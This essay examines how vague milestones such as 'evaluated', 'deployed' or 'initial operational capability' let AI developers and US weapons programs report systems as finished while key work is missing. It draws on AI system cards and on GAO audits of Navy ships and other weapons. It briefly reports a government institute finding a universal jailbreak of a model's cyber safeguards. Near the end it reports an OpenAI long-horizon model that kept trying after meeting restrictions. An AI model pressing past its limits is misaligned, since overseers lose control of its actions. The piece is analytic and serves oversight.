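# How vague milestones let unsafe AI systems count as deployed, evaluated or safe

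## What a milestone is and how it can be vague

A milestone is a named event in a system's development that someone reports as reached or not reached, such as a ship being delivered, a weapon becoming ready for use or an AI model being evaluated. Legislators, customers and regulators seldom see the work behind the report, so they infer from the milestone's name what was done. A milestone is vague when its wording lets the reporting party choose what satisfies it. That party can then truthfully report a system as finished while important work is missing.

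OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is an ordinary example. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had put the model through its "full suite of predeployment safety evaluations". Most readers would take this to mean that OpenAI tested the model before people used it and released the same version it had tested.

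"Deployment" could have begun at any of at least three points here: when the first employee, the first partner or the first member of the public used the model. Before the public launch, OpenAI's staff had been working with a pre-final version, and nearly 200 early-access partners had tried the model on real tasks and sent in feedback. Whether a given test came "before deployment" depends on which point is counted as the start.

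"Evaluated" is just as vague. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints (saved versions of a model from its development) between April 2 and April 9. These "differ slightly from the deployed model", and SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards against misuse for hacking. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that drew forbidden answers to every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final setup because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration fault. OpenAI disclosed all of this, and its sentence about predeployment evaluations was true. But the sentence would also have been true if the institute had confirmed the final safeguards, so someone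 who reads only that sentence cannot tell whether it did.

### The vocabulary of weapons programs

Much of the evidence on vague milestones comes from US weapons programs, because auditors have compared the programs' reports with the hardware for decades. A system is delivered when its builder hands it over to the military. After delivery, a Navy ship goes through further tests, trials and construction before it enters the fleet, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explained in *Navy Shipbuilding* (2017). Engineers check a system's design during developmental testing. Operational testing comes later and has ordinary users run the system under realistic conditions to see whether it can do its job.

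Initial operational capability (IOC) is the point at which a weapon is first usable in its minimum useful form. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* gives the official definition, which is that some of the units due to receive the system have it and can employ and maintain it. Each program sets the specifics in its own requirements document, so two programs can both report IOC and mean different things. Pentagon guidance generally places IOC after successful operational testing, but GAO found that the Navy had routinely declared it on new ship classes without demonstrating that the ships could perform their missions.

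Naval and AI programs are alike in one important respect, which is that the people running them announce milestones to others who cannot easily check them. They differ in at least two. A navy takes delivery from a separate shipbuilder and can object to what it gets, whereas an AI developer releases its own product and no recipient has to formally accept it. A ship also keeps the same hull for decades, while OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026 updates to two models the company first documented in September.

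### What milestones are for

The most basic use of a milestone is to inform people who cannot inspect the system. In AI, system cards serve this purpose. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. For weapons, the Pentagon sends Congress Selected Acquisition Reports, which include milestone dates.

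Reaching a milestone also releases money or permission to proceed. A large weapons program passes through decision points called Milestones A, B and C, which open the phases of prototyping, full development and production. Milestone C is followed by a small production run, operational testing and then a decision on full-rate production. An official called the milestone decision authority approves the program's strategy at the major points. AI companies usually make the comparable decisions internally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what safeguards each risk level requires. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as its counterparts. For GPT-5.5, an internal OpenAI group called SAG found that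 the cyber safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks.

Finally, a milestone can trigger duties. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in a risk area needs matching safeguards before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's first model to reach the next level, "Critical", in cybersecurity, which triggered safeguards even for use by OpenAI's own staff. Release can also create a duty to publish. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, critics accused it of breaking promises to the US government and at an international summit, as Fortune (2025) reported. In weapons programs, IOC starts a cycle of reviews, nominally one every three to five years, according to the reference site AcqNotes' *Initial Operational Capability*. The DAU glossary (2021) labels the smallest Navy and Marine Corps programs "IVT"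 or "IVM", and only the IVT label brings a duty to undergo operational testing.

The reporting party has a reason to declare a milestone early if it brings funds, permission or relief from a budget limit, and late if it brings duties. For example, *Government Watchdog Finds Defective Ships Will Enter Navy*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), relays a GAO finding that a cost cap on the aircraft carrier *Ford* may have encouraged managers to accept ships with more deficiencies to stay under the cap. Costs left over at delivery still have to be paid, and POGO explains that once the post-delivery period ends, the Navy can no longer commit shipbuilding money to the ship and the fleet takes over full financial responsibility for running and maintaining it.

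If a milestone brings obligations instead, the party gains by declaring it late or never. A developer that owes the public a safety report on release has a reason to call its launch a preview, and one that owes expensive safeguards at the "High" level has a reason to find its model just short of it. People can do this in good faith, because vague wording lets them pick the convenient reading and sincerely believe it. A motive also doesn't show that anyone acted on it, and some developers declare a milestone despite the obligations. OpenAI, for example, treated all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as "High" in both cybersecurity and biology (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026).

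### Object, event, evidence, declarer

A milestone can leave open which version of the system it covers (the object), what has to happen (the event), what somebody has to show (the evidence) and who decides whether it has been met (the declarer). One report can be vague in all four ways, but each needs a different fix.

The object of a milestone is the easiest part to overlook. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card covering only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They later added a correction saying that "Pro" is probably the same underlying model with extra computation when answering, and that the practice went back at least to o3-pro. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that the base model's results are "strong proxies" for the Pro version's, and it tests Pro separately where it judges that the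 extra computation could matter. This policy is reasonable, but the two products can fall on different sides of a threshold. Experts score 80% on one OpenAI test of hands-on knowledge relevant to making biological weapons. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.5 scored below that and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, so "the model scores below experts" was true only of GPT-5.5. The gap probably changed little in practice, because OpenAI was already applying its "High" biological safeguards to the launch.

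The object of a milestone also includes the system's safeguards. Anthropic released one model in two configurations under a single system card. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. "The model is safe" could refer to the bare model or to either configuration.

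The GPT-5.6 launch shows how a milestone can be vague about the event it refers to. OpenAI described its card of June 26, 2026 as an account of its safety work "before deployment". That day the models went to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, with general availability planned for the following weeks. This was a limited release, which gives selected outside users access before, or instead of, everyone else. Testing continued during the preview, and OpenAI promised an updated card for the general launch. Deployment therefore began before testing was finished, unless the preview did not count as deployment, in which case outside organizations were using models that had not been deployed. The Astra card of September 2026 is clearer because it treats internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company, separately from external deployment and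 describes safeguards for each.

Evidence can be vague even when everyone agrees on the object and the event. OpenAI sets a rule in advance for some of its tests. For one set of biochemistry questions, it decided that a 30% jump in score over the previous model would warrant further investigation, and GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 points. An outsider can compare those two numbers, but "sufficiently minimize" is a judgement, and outsiders can only ask how SAG reached it. The Navy has had the same difficulty with a policy that ships be "fully mission-capable" at delivery. According to POGO's report on GAO's audit, the policy does not define "mission-capable".

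*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' checklist of the information third parties need to review a chemical or biological evaluation. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* covers eight public documents from four developers. The stronger documents let an outsider trace how the developer went from measured capability, through a threshold and safeguards, to the decision to release. The weaker ones present polished conclusions with too little information about the decision rule, the test conditions or the exact model version.

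The last thing a milestone can leave vague is who declares it met. Several outside bodies tested GPT-5.5, including UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI summarized their findings in its own system card, and its own group judged the cyber safeguards sufficient. Naming the declarer would remove this vagueness, but the declarer would still have an interest in the answer, which is a separate problem.

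*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) illustrates how much drafting a precise milestone takes. It suggests that a developer may use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of the exact model weights, so it identifies the object exactly. The event is any internal use beyond safety testing, and the auditor, rather than the developer, holds the record of the filing date. But the waiting period alone does not specify which test results would count as evidence. The rule also covers only model families "substantially more capable" than the last one to complete its wait, and that phrase is vague.

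### Who informs Congress and who checks

Three US bodies produce most of the public record on weapons milestones, and their reports differ in authority. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits for Congress by collecting program documents, sending questionnaires and interviewing officials. It makes recommendations, which the Pentagon may reject. The law requires it to review major weapons programs every year, and its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 24th in the series, covers 104 of the most expensive.

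The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, explains programs and sets out options for members and committees of Congress. It draws largely on what the military, GAO and others have published, and it does not audit. An IOC date in a CRS report is therefore normally the military's own, and its inclusion in the report does not confirm it.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent test office that is part of the department but separate from the services that buy the weapons. The office approves operational test plans for major programs and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable. By law, a major program must complete initial operational testing before it goes beyond low-rate production. UK AISI and CAISI are the nearest equivalents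 in AI, but for GPT-5.5 both worked with the versions OpenAI gave them.

### Three terms from measurement, and four views

A construct is the abstract property one wants to know about, such as safety or readiness. One construct in OpenAI's framework is a model's capacity for AI self-improvement, which counts as "High" when it matches that of a "performant mid-career research engineer".

An operationalization is the observable test or rule that stands in for a construct. To operationalize self-improvement, OpenAI used four sets of tasks. In one set, the model has to diagnose 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments.

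Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a measurement to draw conclusions about the construct. GPT-5.5's median score on the bugs was 50.5%, and validity here depends on how well such scores support OpenAI's conclusion that the model falls short of the engineer.

Validity and vagueness are separate faults. "Passed this test on this date" leaves nothing open and may still be poor evidence of safety.

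Views on how to define milestones fall roughly into four camps. Government auditors want a milestone to record performance that the system has demonstrated. Advocates of fast release would declare a system usable early, give it to users and use what they learn to improve it. Measurement theorists trust a milestone only once evidence shows that its test tracks the property it stands for. Researchers who study gaming, which means meeting the wording of a target without achieving what the target was supposed to show, expect any rewarded milestone to lose its meaning over time, however carefully it is worded.

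## The auditors' case for milestones that record demonstrated performance

The strongest form of GAO's position is that a program should declare a milestone only when its system has demonstrated the performance the milestone's name implies. Someone should write down the required performance beforehand, and someone outside the program should check whether the system meets it.

A legislator who hears that a ship is operational wants to know whether it will work when the Navy sends it somewhere. Results under realistic conditions are better evidence of that than the date the shipyard finished its work. The criteria have to be set before the results are in, because a program that picks them afterward can nearly always find some that it has met. Program managers also answer for cost and schedule, which gives them a reason to interpret ambiguous results generously, so someone else should judge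 the results. Testing should start early, since a design fault costs far less to fix on one ship than on ten.

GAO accepts that shipbuilding is complex and that "a certain amount of deficiencies can be expected". A navy could follow its advice and still send an untested ship to sea in an emergency, as long as it stopped reporting the ship's class as operational.

### Eight ships

The fullest evidence for this view is the audit of new Navy ships that GAO published in July 2017 for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The auditors chose eight ships that builders had delivered within the previous five years or were due to deliver in 2016, with a mix of shipyards, classes, and early and late ships of a class. They describe the sample as non-generalizable, so it can't be used to estimate a defect rate for the whole fleet. Six of the eight, together worth $6.3 billion, had gone through their post-delivery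 work and joined the fleet. The other two, the carrier *Ford* and the destroyer *Zumwalt*, were the first of their classes and still had years of work ahead.

GAO judged how complete the six ships were by three measures that Navy program managers had named. Between delivery and handover to the fleet, the Navy reduced significant construction deficiencies from 363 to 45 and systems below the minimal functional standard from 139 to 54. The third measure, which isn't evaluated at delivery, was open reports of significant faults in mission-essential equipment, and there were 53 at handover.

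The number of deficiencies varied widely between ships. The destroyer DDG 112, the 62nd of its class, reached the fleet with four minor construction deficiencies. The Littoral Combat Ship LCS 4, the second of its variant, arrived with 183, including a radar fault that could have launched countermeasures by accident. The Navy took nearly four months after handover to correct that fault. Fleet officials told GAO that they were generally satisfied with DDG 112 and the submarine SSN 782 but had concerns about the other four.

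The figure of 363 also leaves out the most serious faults. It counts only "Part I" deficiencies, the second most serious grade that the Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey gives to faults it finds during sea trials. A Part I deficiency is likely to make the ship unseaworthy or substantially reduce its ability to carry out a mission. The most serious grade, "starred", is for deficiencies that significantly degrade the ship's ability to perform a mission or prevent the crew from living aboard safely. For the submarine, GAO used the program office's count of three, although the inspectors had counted 17, so the baseline depends slightly on whose count is used.

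Before delivery, the Navy has to correct every starred deficiency or get a waiver from the Chief of Naval Operations, its most senior officer. Inspectors recorded 117 starred deficiencies on the eight ships. The Navy corrected 12 before delivery, and the Chief waived the other 105, or 90%. Some waivers were harmless. For example, one let the fleet install a mast that the submarine's crew uses only in certain operations. But a ship counts as "delivered" whether its waived deficiencies are harmless or dangerous. The inspectors recommended accepting the ships, and they told GAO that they had advised against a delivery once in 18 years. They are independent of the program offices, but even an outside check evidently does little if it almost never ends in a refusal.

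### What counted as a complete ship

Navy policy required programs to hand over complete ships, "free from both contractor and government responsible deficiencies", but did not define which deficiencies counted. GAO asked the seven program offices responsible for the eight ships what makes a ship complete at handover, and no standard appeared in all seven answers. Six offices said all starred deficiencies must be corrected, four said all Part I deficiencies must be corrected, and three said the main shipboard systems must be installed, tested and certified.

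Officials in every office said that a ship with no deficiencies was unrealistic. The officials responsible for the policy used their own interpretation, which counts a ship as free from deficiencies once all its defects have been "adjudicated", meaning that the Navy has identified them and has a plan to fix them. A ship could therefore qualify with a hundred known defects still unrepaired.

Navy officials and inspectors also disagreed about when the policy required ships to be free of defects. In 2013, officials in the office of the Chief of Naval Operations told GAO that the deadline was delivery. GAO recommended that year that the Navy settle the question, but the Navy's 2014 revision of the policy did not. The officials who revised it said they had not been aware of the recommendation. By 2017, the office of the Chief of Naval Operations said the deadline was handover to the fleet, while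 the inspectors still read it as delivery.

Program offices and the fleet also meant different things by quality. The communications system on two Littoral Combat Ships kept failing, and the Navy had no spare parts for it. Fleet officials called the system's quality poor, but program officials told GAO that it met quality expectations because the builder had installed it to the contractor's specifications.

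The policy made the inspectors responsible for recommending each ship for introduction to the fleet, but they made no such recommendations. Their last scheduled inspection came before the post-shakedown availability, when shipyards correct faults, finish construction and install new equipment late in the post-delivery phase. On the six ships, this period lasted 3 to 16 months and cost $30 million to $83 million, and normally no independent inspector checked the work afterward. On the amphibious ship LPD 25, inspectors found leaking couplings in October 2013 and made their last visit in November 2014. The program repaired the couplings in June 2015, and the fleet received the ship the next month. Fleet engineers said the new couplings, which were meant to last the life of the ship, soon failed too and had to be replaced roughly every three months, at about $600,000 each time. Program officials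 told GAO that the cause was a manufacturing defect that had since been corrected.

The testing of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards had a similar gap, because the last effective outside check came before the last fix. Another sea trial would need a ship, a crew and new funding, whereas the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to find its jailbreak. If anything, an AI developer has less excuse for leaving the final version unchecked.

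### Operational before testing

Operational testing determines whether a ship class is operationally effective, meaning that an ordinary crew can perform its missions with it, and operationally suitable, meaning that the Navy can keep it working in the field, which includes reliability and safety. Pentagon guidance from 2015 scheduled initial operational capability (IOC) at the same time as this testing, not before it, even for accelerated programs meant for cases such as wartime need. GAO compared this guidance with the definitions the ship programs used.

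| Ship class | What counted as IOC | Operational testing at IOC | Outcome of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio amphibious ships (LPD 17) | Lead ship finishes its post-shakedown repair period | Not started | Failed at first; passed in 2012, 4 years after IOC |
| Arleigh Burke destroyers, Flight IIA | Same | Not started | Effective but unsuitable at first; passed in 2012, 11 years after IOC |
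| Virginia submarines, Block 2 | Same | Not started | Passed 2 years after IOC |
| America assault ships (LHA 6) | Same | Not started | Due about 15 months after IOC |
| Ford carriers | Same | Due to end about 2 years after IOC | Still to come in 2017 |
| Zumwalt destroyers | Same | Due to end before IOC | Still to come in 2017 |
| Littoral Combat Ships | One mission package installed and tested on a ship; trained crew and support available; lead ship deployable | Completed with one mission package | Pentagon test office found both variants unsuitable |

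None of the seven programs required a favorable test result for IOC. Six tied IOC to the end of a repair period. GAO calls this a schedule-driven milestone because a ship reaches it by finishing planned work, regardless of what the ship can do.

The submarines and the San Antonio class both reached IOC through the same event, before either had begun operational testing. The submarines passed that testing two years later, while the San Antonio ships failed and needed years of changes. Someone in Congress who knew only that both classes had reached IOC could not have told them apart. Finishing a test before declaring IOC is not enough either, as the Littoral Combat Ships show. The Navy declared IOC after completing the testing with one mission package, although the test office had judged both variants unsuitable. The Navy's own testers also found one variant unsuitable but passed the other.

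### The San Antonio class

GAO uses the San Antonio (LPD 17) class of ships to show how an early declaration can hide problems. The Navy had defined initial operational capability (IOC) as the end of the lead ship's repair period, so it declared the class operational in about 2008, before any operational testing. On its first deployment, the lead ship had a severe engineering breakdown that limited its availability for several years.

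After the breakdown, the head of the Navy's operational test force reported that the class was not operationally suitable, and that it was effective except for its combat system. The Navy then spent nearly three years on further tests and made many design changes. In December 2012, four years after IOC, its testers found the class suitable and effective. By then the Navy had ten of the ships completed or under construction, and seven had gone to the fleet.

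The Navy's milestone therefore described the class as operational for four years before its testers could agree. The case is limited evidence of what a stricter rule would have achieved. GAO does not give the cause of the breakdown, so operational testing might have missed it. A later IOC date would not by itself have stopped the shipyards from building more ships. Earlier testing would probably have revealed the design problems while fewer ships needed changing, and GAO's argument depends only on this smaller benefit.

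### A drone declared ready without its main capability

The MQ-4C Triton, the Navy's long-endurance surveillance drone, tests the auditors' view differently because its written criterion for initial operational capability (IOC) concerned what the aircraft could do. The program needed two aircraft able to collect signals intelligence, from sources such as communications and radar, along with their support systems. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-4C Triton* (2025) found that the Navy declared IOC in August 2023 without two such aircraft.

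The Navy had known of the problem for months. In January 2023 the executive office above the program certified the Triton as ready for initial operational testing. The Pentagon's test office refused to approve the test plan because the signals-intelligence systems were too immature for a realistic test, and it listed four criteria that the Navy had to meet first. The Navy declared initial operational capability that summer anyway. In January 2025 Navy officials said they had corrected every deficiency blocking the test, but the test office and the Navy's own developmental test squadron disagreed, according to the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General.

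The declaration mattered because the law barred the Navy from retiring the EP-3E, the older aircraft that had done the signals-intelligence work, until it could provide an equal or better capability. The Navy had written that missing the planned IOC could delay the retirement. It retired the EP-3E in November 2024, and DoD OIG concluded that the Pentagon may now have a gap in its signals intelligence. The legal requirement gave the Navy a reason to declare IOC early, although the audit does not show that this reason was decisive.

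By March 2025 the manufacturer had delivered 20 of the 27 planned Tritons, and upgrading just two of them to the latest version had cost $83.1 million. The public version of the audit omits the number of open deficiencies, but Aviation Today inferred from the width of the gaps in the text that there may be more than a hundred from developmental testing alone. The test office's report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton*, brings the story further. Initial operational testing had still not begun, and the Navy had meanwhile fielded five newer configurations without operational testing. The drone's effectiveness in its main signals-intelligence missions "remains unknown". (The test office dates IOC to July 2023, a month before the inspector general's date.)

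"Unknown" does not mean the drone performed badly. Navy officials told DoD OIG that it was useful to the fleet despite its faults, that waiting for full test results can delay new capabilities, and that they had briefed users on the deficiencies. DOT&E's findings partly support them. It judged the version declared operational to be comparable, in collecting imagery, to one the Navy had fielded earlier, so the fleet did get a working camera. But the criterion for IOC and the retirement of the EP-3E both concerned signals intelligence.

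The word "capable" may be part of the problem, since an aircraft can carry signals-intelligence equipment that nobody has shown to work. But a clearer criterion might not have changed the outcome. The test office could withhold approval of the test plan, but the Navy decided whether to declare IOC. The case therefore supports the last part of the auditors' position more than the first two, because a program can define a capability in advance and still declare it early if the outside checker has no say in the declaration.

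Before the report on the Triton, the inspector general had found that the Navy improperly declared initial operational capability (IOC) for three mine-countermeasures systems, as Defense Daily reported in *DoD IG*. The Navy also intended to declare IOC for the MQ-25 Stingray, another drone, before its initial operational testing, and DoD OIG recommended against doing so.

### The tanker and the carrier

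More recently, the Air Force declared IOC for the KC-46 tanker in October 2024, yet the program had still not reached a milestone called "required assets available" when GAO published its annual assessment in July 2026. This suggests that the habit extends beyond the Navy, but the evidence is thin because GAO reports it in a note to a chart and does not explain there which assets are missing or how much they matter.

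The Navy took delivery of the carrier *Ford* in May 2017, after moving 367 compartments out of the construction contract to finish later. According to GAO, the program expected to have only two of the ship's 11 advanced weapons elevators installed by then. The remaining work, tests and trials were to take more than four years and cost nearly $780 million.

Testing has taken far longer than that. GAO reported in 2026 that the scheduled end of initial operational testing had moved from March 2025 to February 2028, more than ten years after delivery. Program officials said the delay makes room for a key test of how quickly the carrier can launch and land aircraft. GAO warns that problems found so late could require costly redesign and rework on carriers already in operation. The second ship of the class is due in March 2027, 11 months before testing of the first is scheduled to end.

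The program office answers that the *Ford* began its second deployment in June 2025 and demonstrated its capabilities during it. This is evidence, and testers are allowed to use data from actual missions. But the demands of a deployment depend on events, so aircraft may never have to take off and land at the rate the planned test is meant to check.

### Delivery dates that stay put

The dates that programs forecast for milestones can also mislead. GAO found in its 2026 assessment that the average major program now expects to take just over 12 years from its start to IOC. GAO expects that figure to rise because many programs have delayed the steps that lead to IOC without moving the IOC date.

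Of the programs the auditors examined most closely, two had officially delayed IOC by more than a year since the previous assessment. Eight others had delayed events that IOC depends on, such as the start or end of operational testing or the decision to begin full-rate production. Because these programs do their work in sequence, delaying an early step without moving the final date leaves less time for the remaining steps. The Columbia-class submarine program's IOC date had slipped by six months, although the program estimated that the first submarine was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

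A year earlier, GAO had counted six programs with IOC delays of more than a year. Anyone following only the IOC dates would have seen that number fall to two and might have concluded that schedules were improving. Six other programs had no current IOC date, and the 12-year average excludes them.

An unchanged date may still be accurate, since a program can have slack in its schedule or find a way to catch up. The auditors infer that further delays are likely from past programs, many of which had already moved their IOC dates. A reader who sees only the official date cannot make that inference, because the evidence for it is in the intermediate steps.

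### Why auditors write "battery, including missiles"

The Army's Dark Eagle is a ground-launched hypersonic missile with a reported range of 1,725 miles. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) describes the unit that operates it, a battery, as having an operations center with a support vehicle, four launchers and up to eight missiles. Most people would assume that a battery in the field has missiles.

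The Army planned to field the first battery in fiscal year 2023. A photograph in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* shows soldiers raising a launcher at Cape Canaveral in March 2023. But flight tests in 2021 and 2022 had reportedly failed, and the first successful end-to-end flight from the Army's own launcher didn't happen until December 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, an Army official said on March 20, 2026, that the battery would receive its first operational missiles "soon".

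A battery with nothing to fire could truthfully be called "fielded," though its crews could still train on the launchers. DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* notes that the Army is buying the system through a fast-track program whose fielding effort covers only the operations center, the support vehicle and the launchers. The Navy's program produces the missiles, so on paper the Army could complete its fielding effort without them.

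GAO therefore wrote, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the Army would not field its first battery "including missiles" until at least the second quarter of fiscal 2026 (January to March 2026), more than two years after the original goal. With those two words, the Army cannot meet the milestone by fielding launchers alone, but it can still meet it without showing that the weapon works. The test office, DOT&E, reported that it had too little data to judge whether the weapon works and did not expect enough until early 2027.

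The Congressional Research Service quotes GAO as expecting the second battery, with missiles, in the second quarter of fiscal 2027, but Breaking Defense reports from the same assessment that the battery has been delayed to fiscal 2028.

### The Navy's replies

The Navy argues that some deficiencies in its ships are normal. Program officials told GAO that certain faults do not justify a delay because they barely affect what a ship can do or would take too much time and money to correct. GAO largely accepts this, but objects that the policy made no allowance for such cases, so each program office decided for itself which faults to leave uncorrected.

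The Pentagon formally rejected the 2017 audit's recommendation to clarify the delivery policy, saying that several instructions govern ship quality. GAO called this "puzzling" because Navy acquisition officials had confirmed during the audit that the delivery policy was the main instruction.

The Pentagon also defended holding the last inspection before the final repair period. This timing lets shipyards fix what the inspection finds, just before the builder's guaranty expires and while the program can still commit construction money to repairs. These are good reasons to inspect at that point but, as GAO replied, they are not reasons against a second inspection afterwards to check whether the repairs had worked. Inspectors saw benefits in an extra trial but said it would need more funding, and the Navy had not compared that cost with the cost of leaving repairs unchecked.

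The Pentagon now partly agrees with the auditors' recommendation, though it still sees no need for a study of inspection timing. Inspectors also use "Special Trials" much more often before ships join the fleet. According to GAO's record of the Navy's response, every ship that had its final contract trial in fiscal 2022 later had a Special Trial or a retrial.

The Navy has made little progress on defining a complete ship. The Pentagon now partly agrees with that recommendation too, but as of April 2025 the Navy had not made the promised update to its policy, and officials thought it impractical to define fully what a complete ship is and when a ship should be complete. They have a point, because one definition would have to cover both a submarine's mast and a carrier's elevators. But a partial definition looks feasible. Six of the seven program offices had already named the correction of all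 starred deficiencies, so the Navy could have started there. GAO notes that the Navy's own inspectors have recently called the missing definition a key reason faults pass to the fleet.

The Pentagon agreed in 2017 to explain initial operational capability (IOC) in its reports to Congress, and by December 2018 the Navy had begun to include IOC definitions for some ships that had not yet reached it. The Navy does not plan to revisit definitions that its leaders have already approved. It promised better definitions for new programs and, according to GAO, wrote one for its new guided missile frigate. In November 2025 the Navy cut the frigate program from 20 ships to two.

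GAO had asked for two more milestones in the reports to Congress: the date a ship is handed over to the fleet and the date it is ready to deploy. The Pentagon added the handover date but withheld the other as too sensitive. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented because the Pentagon had met the recommendation's "spirit".

DoD OIG was just as lenient about the Triton. It had asked the Navy to develop guidance limiting when programs may declare IOC before initial operational testing. The Navy agreed with the intent but replied that "no additional guidance is needed". DoD OIG closed the recommendation, which by its own definition means that it has verified the agreed corrective actions. Someone who saw only "closed" would probably assume that the guidance exists.

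## The case for declaring early and improving in use

Advocates of fast release start with the harm of waiting. While a new weapon is in development, soldiers keep using the old one and their enemies keep building. GAO's auditors also recognize this harm. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes how delays to new programs, such as the KC-46 tanker, force the Pentagon to spend billions on maintaining 40- and 50-year-old equipment, which leaves less money to fix the problems that delayed the new programs.

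Long projects also risk building to outdated requirements, because a program traditionally fixes them years ahead and sticks to them even if the threat and the technology have changed. In a November 2025 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that the Pentagon often took more than 300 days just to approve one requirements document (Rev transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*).

The third argument is that users find faults that testers miss. General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, wanted experimental equipment in the field as quickly as possible. "Give them a 60% solution, they'll figure it out," he said at an event on drone warfare recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). Another speaker, the former Pentagon program director T.S. Allen, said Ukraine's forces update their software in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically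 takes months or years.

If these arguments are right, a system should be declared "operational" once it is worth using, and improved after that. Hegseth wants buyers to judge a weapon by "mission effectiveness, not specification compliance". A drone that misses several written requirements may still be much better than no drone.

### The Pentagon's 2025 reform

Hegseth said the reform was meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that the Pentagon wastes money or buys something flawed, and operational risk is the chance that troops enter a fight without what they need. The defense scholars Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that overspending was among the greatest dangers when the United States had an uncontested technological edge, but that falling behind is now a far greater danger.

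Hegseth's sentence implies that the two risks are more separate than they are. If a weapon has a fault that nobody tested for, soldiers may discover it in combat, and the acquisition risk becomes an operational one. The trade is worthwhile only when a flawed weapon is better than what troops would otherwise have. That condition is easy to meet for a unit with no drones, but much harder when the new system replaces something that works, as the Triton drone replaced the Navy's EP-3E aircraft.

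Hegseth abolished the existing system for approving requirements. The Pentagon, which has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025, published its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* alongside the speech. The strategy gives officials a "mandate to accept more risk", moves decisions to lower levels, cuts reviews and promises rewards to managers whose risks succeed. For most programs it also returns oversight of testing to the military departments, which buy the weapons. Hegseth called early and frequent testing essential at certain stages but objected to "testing for the sake of testing". The Associated Press reported critics' warnings that faster deals could reduce oversight and invite abuse.

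Under the reform, new officials called portfolio acquisition executives each run a group of related programs and may give up some performance to gain speed. Hegseth said that programs would have fixed fielding dates, goals for unit cost and "reasonable mission effectiveness standards", and that "all other attributes must remain tradable". He also said that the executives' scorecards would mainly measure how long it takes to get weapons to troops. The executives who decide how much performance is enough therefore have a strong reason to settle for less. As a check, the strategy provides councils where executives discuss larger trades with military users. But it says that executives "can" bring such trades to a council, without saying whether they must.

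Hegseth complained that some requirements under the old system were "so vague that nobody knows what done actually looks like". But the standard he prefers, an "85% solution", has the same problem, because it doesn't identify the missing 15%. A surveillance drone might meet 85% of its requirements and still be unable to collect intelligence, which is its purpose.

There is also reason to doubt that policies meant to speed up delivery do so. Hegseth opened by reciting, almost word for word, a speech on Pentagon bureaucracy that Donald Rumsfeld had given as defense secretary on September 10, 2001. In January 2020 the Pentagon rewrote its acquisition policy to emphasize fast delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) shows that the average time major programs expected to need for an initial capability rose from about 10 years in 2019 to about 12 in 2025. The comparison is rough, since the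 two averages cover different sets of programs and many of the later ones began under the old rules, but it offers little evidence that the new policy sped up delivery.

### Iterative deployment of AI models

AI developers have their own version of the argument, which they call iterative deployment. They release a model, watch how people use it, and apply the lessons to the next one. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, and it withheld an early language model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. In a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company argued that developers make each new system safer by learning from the one people already use, and that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

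OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the point about testing more directly, concluding that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". OpenAI's staff had been using a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, and they saw unwanted behavior that the company's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

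This is good evidence that use reveals faults, though it is one company's account of its own model. OpenAI might have found some of the faults earlier, since it says that an evaluation should match the length of the tasks a model will really perform, and its old ones were meant for models that worked for shorter periods. The episode also casts doubt on the assumption that each system prepares developers for the next. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, so OpenAI had not learned from them what to test for.

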